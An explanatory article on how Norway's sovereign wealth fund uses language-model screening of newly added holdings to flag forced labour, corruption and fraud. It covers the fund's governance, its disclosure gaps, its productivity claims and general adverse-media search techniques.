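# How Norway's sovereign wealth fund uses AI to find risks in the companies it buys

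## The fund and what it announced in February 2026

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, often called the Oil Fund, is the world's largest sovereign wealth fund, a pool of investments that a state owns and saves for later. The state pays its net cash flow from oil and gas into the fund and withdraws enough each year to cover the deficit in the rest of its budget. On 30 June 2026 the fund was worth 22,683 billion kroner, with 72.1 percent of it in shares, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Record high krone return in the first half of the year* (2026). In February 2026, Reuters' *Norway's wealth fund using AI to screen for ESG risks* reported that the fund was worth $2.2 trillion and held stakes in around 7,200 companies, which made up about 1.5 percent of all listed shares.

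The Norwegian state owns the fund on the people's behalf. The Storting, Norway's parliament, endorses the choices that most affect risk and return, and the Ministry of Finance sets the strategy. Norges Bank, the central bank, invests the money through its investment arm, Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM). NBIM's staff buy and sell investments and vote at shareholder meetings independently of the ministry.

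The savings help to pay for pensions and let later generations share in the oil money. NBIM must earn the highest return it can at an acceptable level of risk, and manage the money responsibly within that aim. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance stated in its white paper of March 2026 that the fund is a tool only for long-term saving, and that politicians should pursue their priorities through the state budget (about 27 percent of which the fund was due to finance that year). NBIM says it looks for forced labour in companies' factories because it expects companies with serious problems of this kind to be worse investments in the long run.

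### Why the fund owns companies it never picked

The ministry judges NBIM's equity results against a benchmark index, a list of shares with a weight for each. It builds the list from the FTSE Global All Cap, an index maintained by FTSE Russell, and at the end of 2025 the list held 7,397 companies in 44 countries, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Benchmark index*. The ministry designed the benchmark so that NBIM could copy it closely and cheaply. NBIM may depart from it within limits, and the resulting gain or loss relative to the benchmark is its excess return. The departures are small. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Pension Fund 2025* (2025) estimates that the benchmark explains more than 99 percent of the historical variation in the fund's return.

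The decision to buy a new company therefore often starts outside Norway. Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) explains in *Responsible investment 2025*, the annual report that also carries the February 2026 announcement, that the index provider announces four times a year which companies will enter and leave the index, and that NBIM invests in most of the entrants. An investor who copies an index buys a company because it is on the list, so the fund's staff may not have heard of the company a month earlier.

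Many of these companies are small. FTSE Russell aims to cover the same share of the market in every region, so even very small companies qualify in regions where most companies are small. It also adds more companies to the list from time to time. In 2021 the ministry decided to cut the benchmark from nearly 9,000 companies to an expected 6,600. But in August 2023 FTSE Russell added a batch of Chinese companies that foreigners could newly trade through a link between the mainland exchanges and Hong Kong, which brought the total to 7,300. Norges Bank's *Government Pension Fund Global*, a December 2024 letter to the ministry, describes these changes and reports that small companies in emerging markets made up about 22 percent of the companies on the list and under 1 percent of its value.

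Twenty-two percent of 7,300 companies is about 1,600. One percent of the fund's shares in mid-2026 was about 164 billion kroner, so holdings at those index weights would average at most about 100 million kroner, in a fund more than two hundred thousand times that size. NBIM's chief executive, Nicolai Tangen (2026), put the number of staff at 680 in *Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global*, his opening statement to a parliamentary hearing. With 7,300 companies in all, that is more than ten for each employee, including the lawyers and the IT department. A 100-million-kroner holding can hardly justify weeks of an analyst's time, and the ministry has noted that less information exists about small companies.

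The ministry has since decided to remove small emerging-market companies from the benchmark. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Annual white paper on the Government Pension Fund* (2025) announced the change in April 2025. The ministry expected it to bring the list down to around 5,700 companies and planned to phase it in. The list still had 7,397 companies at the end of 2025, so most of the reduction evidently lay ahead. Once it is complete, fewer tiny companies will enter the fund through the index. Some obscure ones will probably still enter because NBIM also hires outside managers to pick shares, mainly in emerging markets and among small companies in developed ones.

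### Selling for money and excluding on principle

Evidence of forced labour can lead the fund to drop a company in two different ways, and some of the press coverage in February treated them as one.

A risk-based divestment is an investment decision. NBIM sells a company's shares, or declines to buy them, because it has concluded that the company's conduct or governance makes it a poor investment. The company stays in the benchmark index, so the decision raises NBIM's return relative to the index if the shares do worse than the market and lowers it if they do better. NBIM can reverse the decision if the company improves.

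An ethical exclusion bans the fund from investing in a company, regardless of any forecast about its share price. The ministry writes the guidelines, which cover products, including tobacco, coal and several types of weapon, and conduct, such as serious human rights violations or severe environmental damage. Until November 2025, the Council on Ethics, an independent body that the ministry appoints, investigated companies and made recommendations. The Executive Board of Norges Bank then considered whether shareholder pressure might work better before making a decision, and Norges Bank published the names of excluded companies. An excluded company also leaves the benchmark index, so the ban does not affect NBIM's results relative to the index.

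The same facts can support either decision, but one depends on whether the company will lose the fund money and the other on whether it is wrong for Norway to own it.

For now, only the financial question can lead to a sale in a new case. On 4 November 2025 the Storting asked the government to review the ethical framework. Three days later the government appointed a committee, and the ministry issued temporary guidelines under which Norges Bank may lift old exclusions but not decide on new ones. The committee delivered its report on 15 October 2026, according to the Norwegian government's *Utvalg som skal vurdere det etiske rammeverket for Statens pensjonsfond utland* (2026). It proposes that Norges Bank start, as a general rule, with active ownership, which means influencing a company through meetings and votes, and keep exclusion as an option if that fails. The Council on Ethics would still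 assess companies but would no longer recommend what to do about them, according to *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), an article from the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH). The ministry planned to put the report out for public consultation and then go to the Storting. The temporary guidelines apply until a new framework is in place.

Meanwhile, the Council on Ethics keeps sending its concerns to Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM). NBIM's *GPFG half year results 2026* (2026) lists three ways to follow them up: dialogue, voting and risk-based divestment. Under these rules, if the fund sells its shares in a company over newly discovered forced labour, that is a financial decision, even if the moral case is also strong.

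### What NBIM wrote

The announcement of 26 February 2026 takes up one page of the annual report, under the heading "AI-enhanced risk monitoring". Nearly every sentence on that page contains an important qualifier.

NBIM wrote that in 2025 it began using large language models to screen every company on the day it enters the fund's equity portfolio. These models are AI systems, such as Anthropic's Claude, that read and write text and that users can equip with search tools. NBIM's statement applies only to companies newly added to the equity portfolio, not to the thousands the fund already held or to its bonds and buildings.

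This first-day scan covers a wider range of public information than data vendors typically do. Data vendors sell investors ratings and alerts about companies' conduct. When the model finds something related to one of NBIM's key themes, it searches further and writes a summary with some context. Every day, staff receive the resulting risk assessments for the previous day's investments.

The fund says that within a day of its investment, the tools flag new companies with "potential links to, for example, forced labour, corruption or fraud". No person has checked a flag at that point, and it may be a false alarm.

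The 24-hour figure is the time from purchase to flag, so the fund is already a shareholder when the flag arrives. NBIM gave no figure for the time from flag to sale. A scan of this kind can shorten the time the fund holds a bad company, but it comes too late to stop the fund from buying one. An earlier check, pre-screening, is meant to prevent such purchases, and NBIM runs it each quarter on companies about to enter the index.

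NBIM added that international media coverage and vendors' alerts had "often" not captured the information. In the next paragraph, it explained that news about smaller companies in emerging markets may be limited to small outlets in local languages, so it was not claiming that nobody had reported the information. A local reporter may well have published the story first, since a search of public sources can only find what somebody has already made public. In that case, the fund's advantage lay in finding the story, reading it and taking it seriously sooner than other investors did.

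The next sentence describes the role of people: "We always review the information before we make an investment or risk decision." This rules out automatic selling but doesn't specify who reviews the information, what they check a flag against or how much evidence they require before acting. NBIM has reason to keep this review. Cyprus Mail's *Norway wealth fund moves towards some AI driven decisions* (2026), a report on a fund seminar that April, quoted officials who expected AI systems to make some investment decisions eventually, under human supervision, but not yet, because the tools still make errors.

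Finally, NBIM wrote that "in multiple instances" it identified and sold such investments before the broader market reacted to the risks, "avoiding potential losses". It did not say how many instances there were. The wording implies that other investors did eventually react, presumably by selling, but NBIM gave no dates or prices that would show how far or how soon the shares fell.

### How the press told it

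Reuters reported the news the same day. The Irish public broadcaster RTÉ published a fuller text of the story, *Norway's wealth fund using AI to screen for ESG risks* (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance). It correctly says that the models screen companies on the day they enter the portfolio, and it keeps the point about local-language outlets. But it omits the sentence on human review, so it describes the flags and the early sales without mentioning that anyone checks the flags before the fund sells.

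*World's Largest Sovereign Wealth Fund Embeds AI Into Portfolio Management*, an article in the trade magazine Chief Investment Officer, quoted the sentence on human review but misstated the scope, saying that the fund was using language models "to screen all of its investments". It also described the flags as pointing to possible violations of the fund's ethics policies, though the screen is a financial one. TradeArabia's *$2 trillion Norway fund deploys AI to crack down on ESG breaches*, which relayed another outlet's story, said Claude was scanning more than 7,000 companies for forced labour, corruption and fraud.

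These broader versions misread the February passage but described the fund's wider practice fairly accurately. Huanqiu's *全球最大主权财富基金*, a Chinese news report that drew on the American broadcaster CNBC, said NBIM had confirmed that its ESG risk team had used Claude daily since November 2024 to monitor the whole portfolio. In April, Cyprus Mail reported that staff used their AI tools for tasks that included monitoring the fund's 7,000 companies. In May, Tangen told parliament that NBIM could now monitor all the companies it owns "in most of the world's languages, at any time".

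NBIM reported the 24-hour figure and the early sales only for companies that had just entered the portfolio. Tangen's statement in May was about what the fund can monitor, and he gave no detection time or number of sales for companies it has held for years.

### What NBIM did not disclose

NBIM did not name the companies it sold early. It also did not say how many flags the models raised, how many were false alarms, how many early sales followed or how much money those sales saved. A table elsewhere in the annual report gives the results of four monitoring routines, but it does not list the first-day scan separately, so outsiders cannot work out what the scan contributed.

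The report gives sums in kroner for two cases, but both predate the AI scan's deployment in 2025, so neither can be credited to it. NBIM decided to sell the first company, a steel producer, after identifying problems there in 2018. The second, a small producer of agricultural commodities, entered the index in 2024, and NBIM never bought it.

The Norwegian Ministry of Finance has pointed out, in the context of ethical exclusions and changes of strategy, that other traders could profit at the fund's expense if they knew what it was about to sell. This is a reasonable argument for withholding a company's name before a sale, and perhaps for a while afterwards. It is a much weaker argument for withholding a yearly count of flags and early sales, which would give traders nothing to act on.

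## The steps of the fund's risk screening

Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) can run five kinds of check on a company that joins the benchmark index. NBIM's annual report lists four of them, with the number of companies analysed in each during 2025. The fifth is the first-day scan.

| Check | When NBIM runs it | Companies covered | Companies analysed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-screening | Every quarter, before buying | Those about to enter the benchmark index | 423 |
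| First-day scan | The day a company enters the equity portfolio | New holdings | Not disclosed |
| Daily monitoring | Every day | The portfolio and the index | 200 |
| Quarterly monitoring | Every quarter | The portfolio and the index | 695 |
| Thematic assessment | When NBIM picks a topic | Selected markets and sectors | 281 |

NBIM screens every company in the index and the portfolio each quarter, more than 7,000 companies, but counts only 695 as "analysed", which evidently means examined more closely. Presumably, software does the initial screening and staff concentrate on the companies that stand out.

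To see what each check might catch, suppose that a small maker of car parts, listed in an emerging market, keeps its migrant workers' passports so that they cannot leave, a common sign of forced labour. The only report of this is in a local newspaper, in the local language.

### Before the purchase

NBIM can first notice the parts maker when the index provider announces that the company will enter the index. Before the change takes effect, NBIM's risk and investment teams assess the sustainability risks in each new company's business model. These include corruption, tax avoidance and the treatment of workers, as well as climate risks. If the teams find a risk that could seriously damage a company's long-term value, NBIM can decide not to buy its shares.

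Pre-screening works well for risks that come from what a company makes and where it operates. Accounts make a coal-fired power producer easy to recognise, but they will not reveal that an employer is holding its workers' passports. Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) acknowledges on its due diligence web page that limited information can make it hard to establish what harm a company is involved in. The team may know that forced labour occurs in the parts maker's country and industry, but the same is true of competitors that treat their workers properly, so NBIM would probably buy the shares.

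Pre-screening also covers only companies about to be added to the index. At the end of 2025, outside managers were investing 1,062 billion kroner for the fund, 5 percent of its value. If one of them buys shares in a company outside the index, no quarterly announcement comes first, so nothing prompts a pre-screening.

### The first day

The first-day scan covers every company that enters the equity portfolio. It is the first check with a good chance of finding the newspaper story, because it looks beyond vendors' data. If it finds the story, staff read about the passports in the next day's risk assessments. They then judge whether the problem is financially material (large enough to affect the company's value) and consider how to respond.

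But if the newspaper had printed its story a month after the purchase, the first-day scan would have found nothing, and only the later checks could have caught the story.

NBIM has not explained why it runs this search after buying. It knows the names of index entrants in advance, so it could search for the same stories before the purchase, when avoiding the company would involve no trading costs. NBIM does not mention language models in its description of pre-screening. One possible reason for the timing is that a search triggered by a purchase also covers companies picked by outside managers. That would justify a scan on the first day, but NBIM could still run an earlier one on index entrants.

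A check can also fail when the bank already has the information, and a faster search does not help in such a case. The *Report for 2025* to parliament from the Supervisory Council, which supervises Norges Bank, describes an example from a related area, the vetting of outside managers in Israel. Norges Bank told the council that it had known about the managers' ownership and links to the Israeli authorities in the relevant cases, but that its assessments had been inadequate. It was reviewing its procedures.

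### After the first day

From then on, the parts maker is one of more than 7,000 companies under routine monitoring. NBIM checks the news every day for severe incidents and controversies. This works well for events such as a factory fire, a police raid or a fraud charge, but less well for a practice that has gone on quietly for years, which may not make the news until somebody exposes it.

Quarterly monitoring relies more on numbers. NBIM bases a set of measures on its published expectations of company boards and fills them in with figures from outside data providers. It can then compare thousands of companies at once, but a measure is only useful if a provider has data on the company. A provider that has never looked into the parts maker's labour practices may have no figure for them, or one derived from the company's own policies.

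Thematic assessments are deeper studies of markets and sectors with particular risks. A study of migrant labour in the parts maker's country might well uncover the passports, since researchers would know what to look for, but someone would have to choose that topic first. NBIM also makes a detailed assessment of any company in which its stake has passed 5 percent during the year. Since the fund owns about 1.5 percent of listed companies on average, most holdings will not reach that threshold.

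NBIM sets priorities by considering how serious and widespread the harm could be and whether anyone could repair it, and the size of the investment affects what it does next. This is a sensible way to use a small staff, but it leaves less attention for small holdings. In a review of climate risk for the Supervisory Council, the accounting firm Deloitte raised a similar concern that NBIM's monitoring might miss the risk in parts of the portfolio. Norges Bank's Executive Board replied that NBIM prioritises the companies with the highest emissions and climate risk, and agreed that it does not specifically assess every company for divestment.

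### From vendor data to language models

Most of these checks are older than the language models. NBIM began making risk-based divestments in 2012. In June 2021 it introduced pre-screening, which applies the same analysis before buying. The pensions magazine IPE reported that autumn that Patrick du Plessis, NBIM's head of risk monitoring, called the new work basically a carbon copy of the old, with only the timing changed.

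By then, NBIM had assessed 442 companies and refused to buy nine after finding that they managed pollution and human rights poorly. It passed another 65 to its ownership department for closer follow-up. Tangen said the aim was to "keep the rotten apples out of the basket", but he warned that some would get in. He explained that little information existed about many of the entrants, so NBIM would have to keep watching them after buying them.

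Norges Bank Investment Management's *Sustainability due diligence*, which covers 2023, describes the process just before the change. Staff used vendors' data, news media, company reports and information from stakeholders, including people whose rights a company might have harmed. They already checked for severe incidents daily, compared companies quarterly and used automated processes. The document does not mention language models.

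NBIM already had daily monitoring and some automation before it used language models. The models mainly changed how much text it could read, and in which languages. Tangen gave the example of a set of reports in 16 languages about the fund's investments, which used to take days to compile and now took about ten minutes, according to Semafor's *Norway’s sovereign wealth fund turns to AI* (2025). He had also told Fortune that AI had greatly reduced the time NBIM needed to monitor companies' risks (Fortune, 2025).

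The shift took about two years. In his introduction to an annual report published in February 2024, Tangen wrote that NBIM had spent part of 2023 working out how AI could benefit its management of the fund (Norges Bank Investment Management, 2024). The ESG risk team began using Claude daily in November 2024, according to a spokesperson quoted by TradeArabia.

NBIM also used AI to research particular themes. When it presented its responsible investment report for 2024, it told journalists that AI models had helped it analyse companies' earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors. It found that mentions of climate transition plans had fallen from a peak of around 30 percent in 2021 to 20 percent in 2024, IPE reported.

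The first-day scan followed in 2025. NBIM has not given the month, so it is unclear how many quarterly rounds of index changes the scan had covered by the end of that year. NBIM also did not name a supplier when it described the scan. Claude is the most likely candidate because the risk team was already using it, but NBIM's staff have other models too. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, NBIM made it available to the whole organisation the same evening, according to *Attacking on all sides*, an article on the investment news site Top1000funds.

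### The "bad apples project"

At a conference in Singapore in June 2026, Oscar Hjelde, a machine learning engineer at NBIM, described a system with a much wider reach. King (2026) reported in *Harnessing AI to help run Norway's US$2 trillion sovereign wealth fund* that its nickname is the "bad apples project", close to the phrase Tangen had used for pre-screening five years earlier. The system is an AI agent, meaning it can carry out a task in several steps with some freedom to choose the next one. NBIM designed it to screen the roughly 7,000 companies in the portfolio for risks that are hard to quantify, such as supply-chain disruption or damage to a company's reputation.

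The agent draws on vendor data, news, government filings and local media in several languages. It flags possible risks, and human analysts investigate them. If the local newspaper published its story about the invented parts maker a year after the purchase, the first-day scan would miss it, but an agent that searched local media for existing holdings might find it.

NBIM has not made public how the agent relates to the first-day scan. The two have much in common, including that both use local-language sources and that people review the results. The agent might be the first-day scan extended to the whole portfolio, or a separate system the risk team uses alongside it. King's account does not mention the first-day scan, and NBIM's description of the scan does not mention the nickname.

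This difference matters for judging the February announcement, because the early sales NBIM reported among new holdings in 2025 are not evidence for an agent that may have been built later or may work differently. Hjelde also doesn't say how often the agent goes through the 7,000 companies. An agent that checked each one daily could find a new story within a day, but one that took several months to get through the list might find it long after other investors had.

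### A small staff that builds its own tools

NBIM had 676 employees in May 2025, usually rounded to 700 by officials, across offices in Oslo, London, New York and Singapore. Tangen told parliament that month that he did not expect the number to grow. Cyprus Mail reported that he expects it to stay about the same while AI shifts jobs from administration towards investment.

The specialist AI team had only ten members in October 2026, according to Digi.no's *Mannstungt i oljefondets KI-satsing* (2026). The team advises other departments, sends engineers to work in them on important projects, and maintains a shared platform where colleagues can build their own tools.

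Employees outside that team build many of the tools. Stian Kirkeberg, NBIM's head of machine learning and AI, said in April 2026 that around half of all employees were coding their own tools with Claude. NBIM first gave all employees AI coding assistants and let them automate simple tasks, then assigned dedicated teams to the harder projects. All employees had to take 30-minute training modules. By August 2025, 40 of them were "AI ambassadors", who promote the technology in their departments on top of their normal jobs. Anthropic provides some of their training.

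The arrangement lets the people who know what a suspicious company looks like adjust a risk-screening tool themselves, without waiting for an outside contractor. NBIM has brought much of its IT work in-house over the past three years, and the Executive Board argues that using fewer outside firms makes the systems easier to control.

A tool that an analyst builds in an afternoon may not get the testing that a dedicated team would give it, although NBIM has not disclosed what testing it requires. The Supervisory Council reported that using AI in more processes creates new weaknesses, particularly in data quality, development and dependence on outside suppliers. NBIM rated its AI risk as moderate but considered that rating very uncertain. The council has asked for a presentation on how Norges Bank uses AI.

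Dependence on one supplier may be the easier problem to manage. Hjelde described the models as a commodity and said that NBIM's advantage was its knowledge of its own business. If that is right, NBIM could replace Claude with a competitor's model, though it would have to retest its tools.

Replacing experienced people would be harder. Thomas Larsen, who leads NBIM's work with outside managers, said he now gives Claude the same tasks that his seniors gave him when he joined as an analyst 12 years earlier. In *Inside NBIM’s AI playbook to hone investment edge*, another Top1000funds article, he worried that he was "at risk of destroying my own pipeline of talent". Risk monitoring could have the same problem, because NBIM relies on people to review what the models find, and junior analysts may learn to do that partly by doing the searching and reading themselves.

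### The claimed savings

NBIM's best-known productivity figures, a gain of about 20 percent and a saving of 213,000 working hours, do not measure the risk screening.

The 20 percent figure began as a target. King reported in 2026 that Tangen had set it three years earlier. By May 2025 Tangen was citing a 15 percent gain, which Semafor traced to internal polls. That August he said at Arendalsuka, Norway's annual political festival, that NBIM was aiming for 20 percent and hoped to be almost 50 percent more effective within two years. Birgitte Bryne, its chief technology and operating officer, said at the same event that NBIM tracked which tools people used and asked employees to quantify what had helped them.

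Employees' estimates are a reasonable way to find out which tools are worth keeping, but they are weaker evidence of how much more work gets done. People can easily remember the hour a tool saved and forget the time they spent correcting its output. NBIM's staff also had a reason to give generous estimates. Larsen recalled Tangen telling a staff meeting that the AI ship was sailing, and that they should get on board or find a new place to work.

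*Securing the Future*, a newsletter from The Profit Elevator, attributes the figure of 213,000 hours to an Anthropic update about NBIM. Divided among 676 employees, that is about 315 hours each, or somewhat under a fifth of a full-time working year. The figure may therefore have been calculated by multiplying the percentage by the total hours staff work, in which case it adds no independent evidence.

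One of the few NBIM-built tools with public details is an assistant that drafts agendas for company meetings from past notes and recent news. NBIM's staff hold about 3,200 of these meetings a year, and a portfolio manager typically spends three hours preparing for each. Even if the assistant eliminated all of that preparation, it would save 9,600 hours a year, assuming one manager prepares for each meeting. That is less than 5 percent of the claimed total. The rest would have to come from many other tasks, and NBIM has not published a breakdown.

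The claims about money are also hard to connect to risk screening. Tangen said in April 2026 that NBIM had invested millions of kroner in AI and gained billions, without giving exact amounts or a period. Trading could account for much of the gain. He had earlier put the expected savings in trading costs at $400 million a year. By August 2025, NBIM had achieved nearly $100 million of that, or about a billion kroner at the exchange rate of the time.

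Anthropic has a commercial interest in these numbers. It includes NBIM among the customer stories on its website. In May 2025 it advertised a webinar with Amazon's cloud business, *Transforming the world's largest sovereign wealth fund with Agentic AI* (2025), in which Kirkeberg would describe how NBIM deployed AI and measured its impact. That October, Anthropic's *How enterprises are driving AI transformation with Claude* (2025) named NBIM in a passage promoting a new model. The estimates may still be roughly right, but the public versions come from a company that sells the product and a chief executive who has staked a good deal on its success.

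The consultancy Advisense, which examined Norges Bank's IT governance for the Supervisory Council, considered that NBIM's management reports gave the bank's Executive Board too little information to follow progress towards its strategic goals. It recommended that the board state more explicitly which benefits it expected from its initiatives and how staff should report them. The board replied that it already receives such information for major projects and would keep assessing whether it needed more.

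## How a language model searches for forced labour, corruption and fraud

Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) has described its first-day scan in a few sentences and has not published the instructions, sources or code behind it. The general technique is public, though, because banks have a similar task. Anti-money-laundering rules require them to look for news that links their customers to crime, which is called adverse media screening.

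### How banks search the news

*An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) describes three older ways to check customers for negative news coverage (AML stands for anti-money laundering). The cheapest is to search for the customer's name together with words associated with crime, such as "arrested", but this also finds articles about a project's "arrested development". Some banks pay experts to go through the results, which is more accurate but slow and expensive. Others train software to sort the articles, but that takes many labelled examples, and the software still struggles with context and with people who share a name.

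A language model can use the rest of the sentence to tell the two meanings of "arrested" apart, without special training. Chernakov and colleagues built a system that uses this ability and released the code. The system searches Google for a person's name, downloads the top ten results, asks a language model a fixed set of questions about each page and turns the answers into a risk score between 0 and 1.

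NBIM's task differs from a bank's in both the information it receives and its purpose. A new customer gives the bank a date of birth and an address, and the bank can refuse to open the account until it gets an explanation. NBIM buys shares on an exchange, so the company doesn't fill in any forms for it. However, listed companies publish their legal names, directors and main subsidiaries, so they are often easier to identify than a private person with a common name. A bank wants to keep criminal money out, while NBIM wants to know whether a problem will hurt the value of its shares. A director's old fraud conviction might therefore matter a lot to a bank even if it has very little effect on the share price.

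### What NBIM has confirmed

A search of this kind has about seven steps, and NBIM has confirmed only some of them.

| Step | What NBIM has disclosed |
|---|---|
| List the company's names | Nothing |
| Write queries by theme and language | The themes include forced labour, corruption and fraud |
| Retrieve pages and remove copies | The scan covers a wide range of public information; nothing about copies |
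| Match each page to the company | Nothing |
| Extract the allegation | Nothing |
| Search deeper | The model does this when a risk emerges around a key theme |
| Write a summary | The model supplies context; nothing about links to sources |

NBIM's system must have some way to handle the other steps, since searching for a company requires a name, but its methods may differ from general practice.

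An invented example shows where such a search can go wrong. A small food producer listed in India has just entered the fund. Its name is an everyday phrase meaning "good harvest". Eight months earlier, a regional Tamil-language newspaper reported that workers at a fruit-canning plant had received no wages for four months. The article opens with the plant's local name and mentions the company only in the last paragraph.

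### From names to queries

The search starts with a list of names a journalist might use in a story about the company: its legal name, any former names, its name in the local script, and the names of its subsidiaries, plants and directors. Annual reports and company registers contain most of these. A search for the food producer using only its English name will mostly return farming news and festival greetings, while a search for the plant's name in Tamil finds the article directly.

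Searching for a longer list of names finds more relevant stories, but it also returns more stories about unrelated people, especially when directors have common names. One compromise is to search for a director's name only together with the company's name or home town.

The system then combines each name with words for each theme, in each relevant language. Five names, three themes and two languages make 30 queries. For the roughly 7,000 companies that NBIM's "bad apples" agent screens, that would be 210,000 queries a round and, at ten results each, up to 2.1 million pages. A fund of this size could afford that occasionally, but doing it every day would be wasteful because most of the pages would be the same as the day before.

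The choice of search terms matters because an article about forced labour may never use that phrase. According to *Neurosymbolic Feature Extraction for Identifying Forced Labor in Supply Chains* (2025), forced labour is hard to detect partly because of sparse data and a lack of transparency, which force investigators to rely on indirect evidence. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, publishes a list of warning signs that includes withheld wages and confiscated identity documents. A search for "unpaid wages" in Tamil would find the article about the canning plant, which a search for "forced labour" would probably miss. For corruption and fraud, useful terms might include "bribe", "police raid" and "auditor resigns".

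Narrow queries like these give staff less to read, but they find only the kinds of trouble that somebody thought of in advance. Searching for the company's name alone can find problems nobody anticipated, but it also returns many more irrelevant pages. For a multinational, there are too many for this to be practical. A small food producer may have only a few dozen articles written about it, so the model could read all of them.

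### Finding pages and discarding copies

The developers can send the queries to a search engine or to a licensed news archive. A search engine covers court records, union websites, government notices and small outlets that aren't in any archive. But the developers don't control how it ranks pages, and Chernakov and colleagues warn that their system misses any story that ranks too low. A licensed archive keeps articles that have disappeared from the web or are behind a paywall, and it makes a search easier to repeat later. For small companies in emerging markets, the open web is probably a better starting point, since an archive is unlikely to include, say, a regional paper in Tamil.

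Websites often copy each other's news. If three of them reprint the Tamil article, a system that doesn't remove duplicates will count four reports of unpaid wages when only one journalist visited the plant. RepRisk, a Swiss data vendor, collects more than 2.5 million documents a day and is left with about 150,000 after removing duplicates and grouping related articles.

The developers also have to decide which copy to keep. RepRisk keeps the version from the most influential source, which suits a measure of reputational risk because a story does more damage in a national newspaper than in a local one. An analyst who wants to check the facts is usually better off with the original, which has the earliest date and probably the most local detail.

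### Reading the page

The model now has to check whether each page is about the right company. Suppose a rice trader convicted of tax fraud in another Indian state has the same name as the food producer. In the system that Chernakov and colleagues built, the model rates its confidence that a document describes "a person named" followed by the name. Taken literally, that description also fits a namesake. A safer prompt gives the model the company's address, directors and line of business, and asks which details on the page match and which conflict. The system can then discard doubtful matches, which saves time, or pass them on with a warning, which makes more sense when the allegation is serious.

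Developers can translate every article into English first or give the model the original. Translating first means they need only one set of tools and staff in Oslo can read the same text as the model. But translation can garble names and blur legal distinctions, such as the one between a complaint and a charge. Giving the model the original avoids those errors, and the system can still translate the key passages for staff.

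*Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (2025) presents a method for finding news of disasters and terrorist attacks. It begins with a keyword filter, which the researchers had to build separately for English, Spanish and French. A language model then answers a question written in English about the untranslated text. This worked well for Spanish and French, but it may not work as well for a language like Tamil, which is less common online.

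To save effort, the same method gives the model only the headline and first three sentences of each article. That is usually enough to identify an earthquake, but it would not be enough for the article on the canning plant, where the listed company's name comes at the end.

For long documents such as court judgments, Chernakov and colleagues cut each page into overlapping passages of up to 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and give the model only the passages closest in meaning to each question. This takes little computation, but it can separate an accusation from a denial several pages later. Current models can process a whole news article at once, so cutting up the text makes sense mainly for long filings.

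### Recording the allegation

The model extracts from each relevant page who accuses the company of what, when it happened, who published the claim and how far any legal case has got. A rumour, an official inquiry, a charge and a conviction are very different kinds of evidence, but headlines often don't distinguish between them. In the invented case, workers say the plant owes them four months' pay, and the district labour office has opened an inquiry, but nobody has charged the company.

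The ILO defines forced labour as work that people do under the threat of a penalty and have not volunteered for. Late wages alone do not meet that definition, but the case is much stronger if supervisors told the workers that they would lose all their back pay by leaving. The model should record the threat as a separate fact so that staff can see why it applied the label.

Chernakov and colleagues use scores instead. The model rates from 0 to 1 how negative each document is about the person and how risky the reported activity is, based only on what the document states explicitly. The system then averages each rating across the documents. Scores make it easy to rank thousands of names, but averaging works poorly for small companies. If one article scores 0.9 and nine harmless pages score 0, the average is 0.09. However, the model receives the individual scores and the reasons for them before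 it produces its final assessment, so the article can still affect the result. The system also gives a ten-year-old story the same weight as last week's, a weakness the researchers acknowledge.

### Searching deeper and summing up

Once the first round of queries finds the article on the canning plant, a second round might cover the labour office, the local union and the contractor who supplied the workers. The developers can set a fixed number of extra searches, which keeps costs predictable and treats companies alike, or let the model continue for as long as it finds new leads. An open-ended search is more likely to find that the same contractor had a similar dispute at another factory, but also more likely to drift into stories about other people. Under either option, a company gets no second round if the first round missed the article about it.

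In the last step, the model writes a summary. A hypothetical one for the food producer might read: "Workers at a canning plant owned by the company say it withheld four months' wages. The labour office opened an inquiry but has published no outcome. The company denies the claim in a stock exchange filing. All press coverage is based on one article." Each sentence should have a link to its source and, for a foreign-language source, the original wording beside the translation. Without links, an analyst would have to repeat the search to check whether the model had made something up.

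### What vendors' alerts can miss

NBIM did not name the vendors whose alerts missed what its scan found. Critics commonly say that vendors neglect small companies, read few languages, rely on fixed keywords and update slowly.

At least one vendor, RepRisk, does better than that. It checks more than 150,000 sources every day, including local media and social media. Machine-learning models pick out likely incidents, and analysts review and summarise them. Because RepRisk searches for incidents rather than working through a list of companies, it can pick up a company of any size. Its data links more than 300,000 companies to incidents. About 7 percent of them, or roughly 21,000, are listed, which is about three times the number of companies the fund holds shares in. RepRisk gave Swisscom, a Swiss telecommunications company, the example of slavery aboard a Thai fishing vessel, which a local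 paper covered before the *South China Morning Post* did.

A company-by-company search can still find things that RepRisk's alerts miss. The simplest reason is that RepRisk doesn't cover every language. It lists 30, including Vietnamese, which is still to come. Hindi is on the list, but Tamil, Bengali and Urdu are not. RepRisk would miss a story published in Tamil unless another outlet reported it in a language RepRisk covers.

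A vendor that starts from the news also has to work out who owns the canning plant. If its software misses the connection to the food producer, it may record the incident under an obscure private firm, and the food producer's shareholders get no alert. A search that starts from the food producer's own list of subsidiaries avoids this problem because the connection is already known.

RepRisk's risk index also gives less weight to local stories, because it depends partly on the reach of the source and RepRisk classifies local media as having limited reach. An investor who gets alerts only when the index passes a threshold might not hear about the canning plant until a bigger newspaper covers it, even if the incident has been in the database for weeks. Some of what NBIM found missing from alerts may therefore already have been in a vendor's data.

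Fixed categories probably matter less for these themes. Every incident in RepRisk's data has to fit at least one of 28 issues, but the issues correspond to the UN Global Compact, ten principles for companies that cover both forced labour and corruption. The complaint about slow updates applies mainly to ratings, the overall grades that vendors give companies. *Environmental, Social and Governance Sentiment Analysis on Slovene News* (Dodig, Koloski and colleagues, 2026) reports that many smaller listed companies have no formal rating and that vendors update existing ratings infrequently.

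Vendors have strengths that a one-day search lacks. RepRisk's records go back to 2007, and its analysts apply the same rules to every company, which makes companies easier to compare. It makes sense to use both vendor data and a language model's search, as NBIM's "bad apples" agent does.

Neither method can find abuse that nobody has written about, so the fund's Council on Ethics does more than monitor the news. According to the Norwegian Government's *Selected issues*, in 2024 it commissioned two reports on companies in countries where migrant workers face a high risk of abuse.

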